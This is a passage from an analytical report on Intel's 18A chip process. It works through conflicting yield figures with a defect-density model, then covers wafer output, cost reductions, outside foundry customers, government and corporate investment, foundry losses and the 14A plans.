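| Summer 2025 | Reuters' unnamed sources | about 10% | Panther Lake dies that met specifications |
| July 2025 | KeyBanc | 55% | not stated |
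| November 2025 | Pitzer, for Intel | improving 7% a month | not stated |
| July 2026 | KeyBanc, through Wccftech | 85% | not stated |
| November 2026 | Tan, for Intel | 70% | not stated |

### Why 85% and 70% are not comparable

Read as a single series, the last two figures would mean that 18A got much worse between July and November. A simple formula shows how much worse. If defects land on a wafer at random and any one of them ruins a die, the share of dies without a defect is

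yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the defect density. Panther Lake's larger compute tile measures about 1.15 cm². A yield of 70% on a die of that size implies 0.31 defects per square centimetre, and a yield of 85% implies 0.14. The defect density would therefore have more than doubled in four months, during which Intel reported lower costs. That is hard to believe.

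Die size alone could explain the difference. At a constant 0.31 defects per square centimetre, a die of 0.52 cm² would have a yield of 85%, so both figures could be correct at the same time for two different chips. The figures could also measure different types of yield. If 85% of dies passed the basic tests and 82% of those also met their speed and power targets, the parametric yield would be 70%. An analyst might also have quoted the yield of the best recent wafers, while Tan gave an average. KeyBanc's figure might also have been wrong. Tan's figure has the better source, but as chief executive he could choose which measure to give.

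快科技 noted that the industry usually takes an unqualified figure to mean functional yield. Intel's earlier statements give some reason to doubt that reading. Sell's defect density of less than 0.40 in September 2024 would already have meant a functional yield above 63% on Panther Lake's tile, if random defects were the only cause of failure. An increase from 63% to 70% in more than two years would be a poor result, and Tan is unlikely to have called the starting point terrible.

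The Reuters figures support the same conclusion. If 63% of dies were free of defects in late 2024 but only 5% met Intel's specifications, then about 92% of the defect-free dies must have failed for some other reason, such as being too slow or using too much power. Zinsner's remark that Intel had to stabilise performance before it worked on yields fits this explanation. Sell's figure may have been accurate but left out most of the losses. Tan's 70% probably includes at least some of the losses among defect-free dies, although nothing Intel has published confirms this or rules it out.

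The distinction matters a lot for bigger chips. A standard EUV machine can print a die of up to about 8.6 cm² in one exposure, and some AI processors come close to that size. The yield for an 8 cm² die would be only about 8% with 0.31 defects per square centimetre, but about 32% with 0.14.

These estimates are probably too pessimistic. They assume defects are spread evenly at random, but real defects tend to cluster, leaving several on some dies and none on others. They also assume a chip has no redundancy, whereas designers of large processors often include spare cores or memory so that a chip still works with the faulty ones switched off. Finally, they attribute the whole 30% loss in Tan's figure to defects. If some of those dies failed because they were too slow, the true defect density was lower and the yield of a large die would be higher than estimated.

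Intel's own products mostly avoid the low yields of very large dies because they are built from smaller tiles. Seven tiles of 1.15 cm² have about the same total area as one 8 cm² die, but Intel can test each tile before assembly and discard only the bad ones. If 70% of the tiles work, it could use 70% of the silicon, compared with 8% for the large die. Clearwater Forest, a server chip, uses the same approach with twelve compute tiles, though this makes packaging more difficult. Intel could therefore begin selling 18A products at yields that would have caused heavy losses for a customer with one very large die.

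### Output

A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 550 of Panther Lake's larger compute tiles. Intel would get about 55 good tiles from each wafer at a yield of 10%, and about 385 at 70%. Higher yields gave Intel more chips without new machines, in a year when it could not meet demand.

Tan and Zinsner (2026) reported in July that 18A wafer output in the second quarter of 2026 was about 25% above target and more than 50% higher than in the first quarter. Tan said that Intel's factory output of PC processors was growing every month.

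Shilov's report on BlueFin's findings put production at "up to 15,000 wafers per month at both sites", which could mean 15,000 in total or 15,000 each in Oregon and Arizona. Intel's sales make the lower total more likely. By the third quarter of 2026, 18A chips brought in nearly a third of Intel's revenue from PC processors, according to 梁 (2026), in *52年来最惨的一天，暴跌28%英特尔冤不冤？*. Intel estimated the PC market at just over 290 million units in 2025 and expected it to shrink by a low double-digit percentage in 2026, which would leave perhaps 64 million a quarter. If Intel supplied 70% of those, a third of its processors would be about 15 million a quarter.

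At a yield of 70%, 15,000 wafers a month would provide about 17 million compute tiles a quarter. If the two sites made 30,000 wafers a month between them, they would provide about 35 million tiles, enough for more than three-quarters of Intel's PC processors. The comparison is rough because it assumes a market share for Intel, treats every wafer as a Panther Lake wafer, and ignores the months between starting a wafer and selling a laptop chip. But the two results differ enough that 15,000 is more likely the total for both sites.

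That would still be a small operation by industry standards. It is about a third of what one factory of the size assumed in Intel's cost estimates could process, and a tenth of the 150,000 a month that SemiAnalysis thought Intel needed.

### Cost

Intel warned in January 2026 that its gross margin would fall from 37.9% to about 34.5% in the first quarter, partly because it was making more 18A chips, which were still expensive to produce. The actual margin was 41%. Better 18A yields helped, although Zinsner also credited higher prices, a better mix of products and the sale of inventory that Intel had already written down.

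In July he reported that Intel had cut the cost of its main Panther Lake model by roughly 50% since the start of the year. He expected another 20% in 2026 and further reductions in 2027. In October, Intel reported a 40% reduction (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). The baseline had changed, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that costs had risen since July. As 梁 noted, the 40% compared 18A's cost with the first quarter, by which time some of the savings since January had already occurred. If both figures described the same product, its average cost in the first quarter must have been at least a sixth lower than at the start of the year, which is quite possible in a steep production ramp.

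The October figure also gives a rough check on Tan's 70%. The cost of a working die is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of working dies. If the wafer's cost had stayed the same, Intel would have needed to raise its yield by two-thirds to cut the cost per die by 40%, for example from 42% to 70%. But in July, Zinsner had also credited faster processing and greater volume with making wafers cheaper, so the yield probably rose by less than two-thirds. If it was near 70% by the third quarter, it was probably above 42% in the first.

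Intel gave all these reductions as percentages and did not disclose the cost of an 18A wafer or a Panther Lake tile. A chip can still be expensive after a 50% cut if its starting cost was very high. Hsiao also observed that the savings were reaching individual products and the foundry business at different speeds.

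## Outside customers and the foundry's losses, 2024–2026

In February 2024, long before any 18A chip was on sale, Microsoft announced that Intel would make a Microsoft-designed chip on the process, but did not name the chip. Amazon announced plans in September for an 18A networking chip for AI servers.

Other companies wanted to test the process first. Reuters reported in September 2024 that Broadcom, which designs networking and AI chips, had run test wafers through Intel's factory and concluded that 18A was not ready for high-volume production. Patel and colleagues added that the yield problems occurred with early versions of the PDK, before the first complete release, 1.0. Broadcom had therefore judged an unfinished process, though Intel also delivered PDK 1.0 late. In March 2025 Reuters reported that Broadcom and Nvidia were both running tests on 18A. By December, Reuters reported, Nvidia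 had tried the process and stopped moving forward with it.

Microsoft's and Amazon's plans are less clear. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Intel had guaranteed both companies relatively small volumes on 18A. But in November 2026 Tan announced that Intel had "just signed the first customer" for the process (Stan 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). Either the earlier plans had not become full production contracts, or Tan was counting only contracts for the improved version, 18A-P.

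### Why a design cannot simply move to Intel

To move a chip from TSMC to Intel, a customer has to redo most of the chip's physical design. Engineers can keep the description of what the circuit does, but they have to rebuild the circuit from Intel's standard cells, arrange and wire those cells again, and check that every signal still arrives on time. With 18A, they also have to plan the wiring that delivers power from the back of the chip. The customer then pays for a new set of masks and tests the first chips.

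Most companies license some ready-made blocks for their chips, such as memory interfaces and USB controllers, rather than design every part themselves. They prefer blocks that have already worked in chips made on the same process, and TSMC's customers can choose from a large library of these. In December 2024 Patel and colleagues found that 18A's library was small, its process design kit (PDK) was worse than TSMC's, and its support from the makers of chip-design software was weak. Those software companies had little reason to improve their support, because the same work earned them far more at TSMC. These gaps made it harder for Intel to win the customers it needed to attract more suppliers.

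Patel and colleagues estimated that moving an existing design to 18A would cost about as much as creating a new one on TSMC's N2, and possibly more. Only a large order can justify that expense. If a move cost a hypothetical $300 million, it would add $1,500 per wafer to an order of 200,000 wafers, but $15,000 per wafer to an order of 20,000, which could wipe out any discount Intel offered. A company that wants only a small second source in case of trouble in Taiwan would therefore pay a lot for that protection.

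Intel also had little experience serving other chip designers. Patel and colleagues described it as hard to work with, and thought it had missed out on badly needed expertise when its acquisition of Tower Semiconductor, an established foundry, failed. Regulators had blocked the deal, and Intel had no other plan for gaining that expertise.

Some of this has changed since 2024. In January 2026 Tan and Zinsner said that customers now regarded Intel's PDKs as "industry standard". This is Intel's account of what its customers think, and it doesn't cover the number of proven blocks. 18A-P should increase that number, because blocks designed for 18A also work on it, and Intel can prove some of them in its own products before an outside customer needs them.

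### From 18A to 14A and back

Intel had few outside orders for 18A when Tan took over in March 2025. That July, Reuters reported that he was considering whether to stop marketing 18A and 18A-P to new outside customers and concentrate on 14A, where he saw a better chance of winning large orders. Intel would have kept 18A for its own products and existing commitments. The change could have forced Intel to write off hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

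A good argument for the change was that customers choose a process years before they sell a chip made on it, so many that might have used 18A had already chosen TSMC. With 14A, Intel could involve customers while it was still developing the process. But 14A would not reach volume production until 2028, and if Intel offered outside customers nothing before then, it would have no chance to show that it could serve them.

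Intel ended up offering both. It delivered PDK 1.0 for 18A-P at the end of 2025 and discussed the process with internal and external customers. By July 2026, Tan and Zinsner were presenting 18A-P as a competitive node for outside customers and said the production of Intel's own 18A chips gave those customers "important validation". With that production, Intel answered an objection that Broadcom and Nvidia could reasonably have raised earlier, when it had test results but no high-volume product.

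### Money from the government, SoftBank and Nvidia

While Intel looked for customers, three new shareholders strengthened its finances.

| Investor | Amount | Price per share | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, a Japanese investment company | $2.0 billion | $23.00 | August 2025 |
| US government | $8.9 billion | $20.47 | August 2025 |
| Nvidia | $5.0 billion | $23.28 | September 2025 |

Nvidia completed its purchase in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Intel (2026). The two companies also agreed to develop products together, including a Xeon server processor that connects directly to Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia did not commit to using Intel's factories.

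The government received a stake of roughly 10%, mostly for money that Intel already expected. Of the total, $5.7 billion came from grants awarded but not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip-making, and the other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for national security. Intel gave up shares in return for faster and more certain payment, and the government dropped its rights to reclaim earlier grants or share in profits from the projects. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel ceases to own at least 51% of the foundry business. A split of the company, which some former directors wanted, would therefore be more expensive for Intel's other shareholders.

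Supporters of the stake argue that taxpayers should share in the gains if public money rescues a company. The stake also gives the government a reason to help Intel find customers. The main objection is to the government's power to do so, since it sets tariffs on imported chips and regulates many of Intel's potential customers. iClarified's *Apple's Plan to Use Intel for Chip Production* (2026) relayed a report that Apple planned to use Intel after White House pressure during tariff negotiations. If that is right, an Apple order would bring Intel revenue and experience but would be weaker evidence that Apple preferred Intel's process. Intel warned in a 2025 filing that the government's large shareholding could harm its business abroad, where it made 76% of its sales.

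Intel holds some of the government's shares in escrow and releases them as it carries out the Secure Enclave work. When those shares rise in value, Intel has to record a loss. In the second quarter of 2026 this loss was $12.5 billion, and Intel (2026) reported a net loss of $11.0 billion even though its operations made a profit. The charge used no cash and was unrelated to the factories' performance.

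The government, SoftBank and Nvidia invested a total of $15.9 billion. LaPedus (2026), in *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*, counted $28 billion in foundry losses over the ten quarters to June 2026, an average of $2.8 billion a quarter. At that rate, the new money would cover less than six quarters of losses. The comparison is rough because the losses include depreciation on equipment Intel has already paid for, and Intel used some of its new cash for other purposes. It repaid $4.3 billion of debt in the third quarter of 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive. In the second quarter of 2026 it paid a net $12.2 billion to partners that had helped finance its fabs. It later raised another $23 billion by selling shares to the public, as Blackwood (2026) noted in *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*.

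### Who has signed up in 2026

The best-supported claims concern Socionext and an unnamed company, though the evidence for each is incomplete. Socionext, a Japanese firm that designs custom chips for other companies, said in August that it would use 18A-P to develop new chips. The company announced this itself, but a plan to develop chips is not an order for a certain number of wafers.

Tan announced at a conference in Austin on 18 November that the unnamed company had signed a contract. Pushkar Ranade, Intel's chief technology officer, later said the contract was for 18A-P. Intel has not disclosed the order's volume or expected revenue, or when it will name the customer (Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Without a volume, the contract could be anything from a trial product to a major commitment. Stan noted that Intel did not explain how this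 customer differs from Socionext. Three weeks before the announcement, Tan had told investors that two strategically important customers were interested in 18A-P, and the new customer may be one of them.

The reports about Apple are more specific but have weaker support. KeyBanc analyst John Vinh, citing suppliers, wrote in July that Intel had won orders to make Apple's low-end M-series processors, used in MacBooks and iPads, on both 18A and 14A. Low-end chips would be a sensible trial, since Apple could leave its more important products at TSMC. But when Tan announced the first 18A customer, neither Apple nor Intel had confirmed a deal.

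Vinh also believed that Intel had won business from AMD, Nvidia, Marvell, Microsoft, Micron and OpenAI. LaPedus cautioned that it was unclear whether these companies were buying wafers, packaging or both. A customer can have TSMC make its chips and buy only the packaging from Intel, so a list of "foundry design wins" may include companies that have no plans to use 18A.

Under an agreement also announced on 18 November, Microsoft will use EMIB, an Intel packaging technology that connects dies side by side through small silicon bridges, for chips it designs for its Azure cloud service. The companies did not name a chip or give a production date. 박 (2026) reported in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* that the packaging agreement is separate from the 18A-P contract, so it is not an order for 18A wafers.

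The same agreement secures several years' supply of Xeon processors, including the coming Diamond Rapids. Intel will make Diamond Rapids on 18A-P and aims to start volume production in 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *인텔, 3분기 매출 증가에도 주가 급락...PC 침체 4분기 전망이 발목*. Microsoft's purchases of Intel's own processors will thus help fill the 18A-P lines. This helps the foundry's utilisation as much as an outside order would, but other chip designers can learn little from it about being a foundry customer.

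Packaging may bring in substantial revenue sooner than wafers. In July Tan reported a growing backlog for EMIB-T, a newer version of Intel's EMIB packaging, and said customers were due to increase production in 2027. Vinh put its yield at 98% but said substrates, the boards on which the dies sit, were in short supply because only 60–70% came out usable. Zinsner expected packaging and outside wafers each to be worth several billion dollars a year "in the not-too-distant future".

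### What the foundry earns and loses

Intel Foundry's losses have shrunk in every quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Foundry sales | Of which to outside customers | Operating loss | Loss as share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $4.5 billion | $222 million | $2.5 billion | 56% |
| Q1 2026 | $5.4 billion | $174 million | $2.4 billion | 45% |
| Q2 2026 | $5.8 billion | $293 million | $2.1 billion | 36% |
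| Q3 2026 | $6.7 billion | $411 million | $1.9 billion | 28% |

Nearly all of these sales are payments from Intel's own product divisions. Intel subtracts them from its overall results to avoid counting the same sale twice. In the third quarter, it subtracted $6.3 billion, when foundry sales were $6.7 billion.

If Intel charged its PC division $1,000 more for a wafer, the foundry would lose $1,000 less, the PC division would earn $1,000 less, and Intel's total profit would not change. In January Zinsner expected foundry revenue to rise partly because of "Intel 18A pricing". Some of the foundry's improvement since then may come from selling more expensive wafers to Intel's own divisions. But Intel's costs have also fallen, which benefits the whole company.

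The foundry's loss fell by an average of about $290 million a quarter over the last two quarters. At that pace, the foundry would break even in the first half of 2028, somewhat later than Gelsinger's target of 2027. Fewer orders from the PC division or heavy spending on 14A could delay it further.

Sales to outside customers grew from $22 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $411 million in the third quarter of 2026. Part of the increase came from a change in ownership. In September 2025 Intel sold 51% of Altera, its programmable-chip business, and its wafers for Altera became outside sales. Zinsner named Altera and projects for the US government as the main sources of outside revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025. Some of the $411 million came from one-off customer programmes, according to 권.

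In the first three quarters of 2026, outside customers accounted for $878 million, or 4.9%, of foundry sales, compared with 5% in 2023. Intel has reorganised its divisions since 2023, so the two percentages are not perfectly comparable, but the foundry's dependence on Intel's own products has hardly changed. The 18A-P contract that Tan announced in November came too late to affect these results.

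### Why the shares fell in October

Intel published its third-quarter results on 29 October. Revenue rose 21% to $16.5 billion, and data-centre sales grew at their fastest rate in 15 years. The share price still fell about 16% in after-hours trading, according to Martin's *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (2026). 권 put the fall at about 22%, and ServerNews put it at more than 30% in *Акции Intel обрушились более чем на 30 %* (2026), probably because they measured it at different times.

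Investors were reacting mainly to the forecast for the fourth quarter. Intel expected revenue of $15–16 billion, with a midpoint less than 1% below analysts' average estimate. Its profit forecast of 25 cents a share was far below the 44 cents analysts had expected. An accident at Intel's plant in Israel was likely to cost $300 million in sales. Intel also warned that scarce, expensive memory was hurting demand for PCs, and that the slowdown would last at least through the first half of 2027.

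The PC slowdown affects the economics of 18A because Intel has so far used the process mostly for PC chips, but none of this shows whether the technology itself is good. The servers that customers want most use processors made on Intel 3, and 권 reported that limited Intel 3 capacity was holding back shipments. Intel cannot simply make those processors on its 18A lines, for the same reason that an outside customer cannot move a design there cheaply. Intel already makes Clearwater Forest server processors on 18A, and Diamond Rapids should add more server production in 2027.

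### 14A and the demand for commitments

In July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might pause or abandon 14A if it could not find a significant outside customer. It repeated the warning in its January 2026 results. By July 2026 Intel had replaced the warning with a milder reference to its efforts to win designs and "demand commitments" from such customers. It had also decided to "fully commit" to high-volume production of 14A in 2028. Tan attributed the decision to progress with outside customers and higher demand for Intel's own products.

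Technical work on 14A appears to be on schedule. Tan reported in July that its defect density and transistor performance were improving faster than 18A's had. In October, Intel released version 0.9 of the process design kit (PDK), which gives customers nearly final design rules. Intel plans risk production of its own chips in the second half of 2027. It already uses High-NA EUV machines to make some Panther Lake processors in volume, so its engineers can learn to run the machines before 14A depends on them.

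Outside customers have been slower to commit. In January, Tan expected them to start making firm decisions in the second half of 2026 and continue into the first half of 2027. In its October results, Intel named no outside customer for high-volume production on 14A, as Blackwood pointed out.

Under Tan, Intel's rule has been to add capacity only for demand that customers have committed to. Zinsner repeated in July that Intel would match its spending tightly to customer demand. But new production lines take so long to build that Intel cannot wait for every customer to decide and still start volume production in 2028. In January, Intel expected its capital spending in 2026 to be no more than the $17.7 billion it spent in 2025. It has since raised its plan for 2026 to more than $20 billion and expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Zinsner said Intel was already securing orders for machines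 and speeding up clean room construction.

Much of this spending is for Intel's current products, but the commitment to 14A now also depends partly on its own future processors. If outside orders fall short, Intel will have to fill more of the new capacity itself, and it expects PC shipments to drop by about another 10% in 2027.
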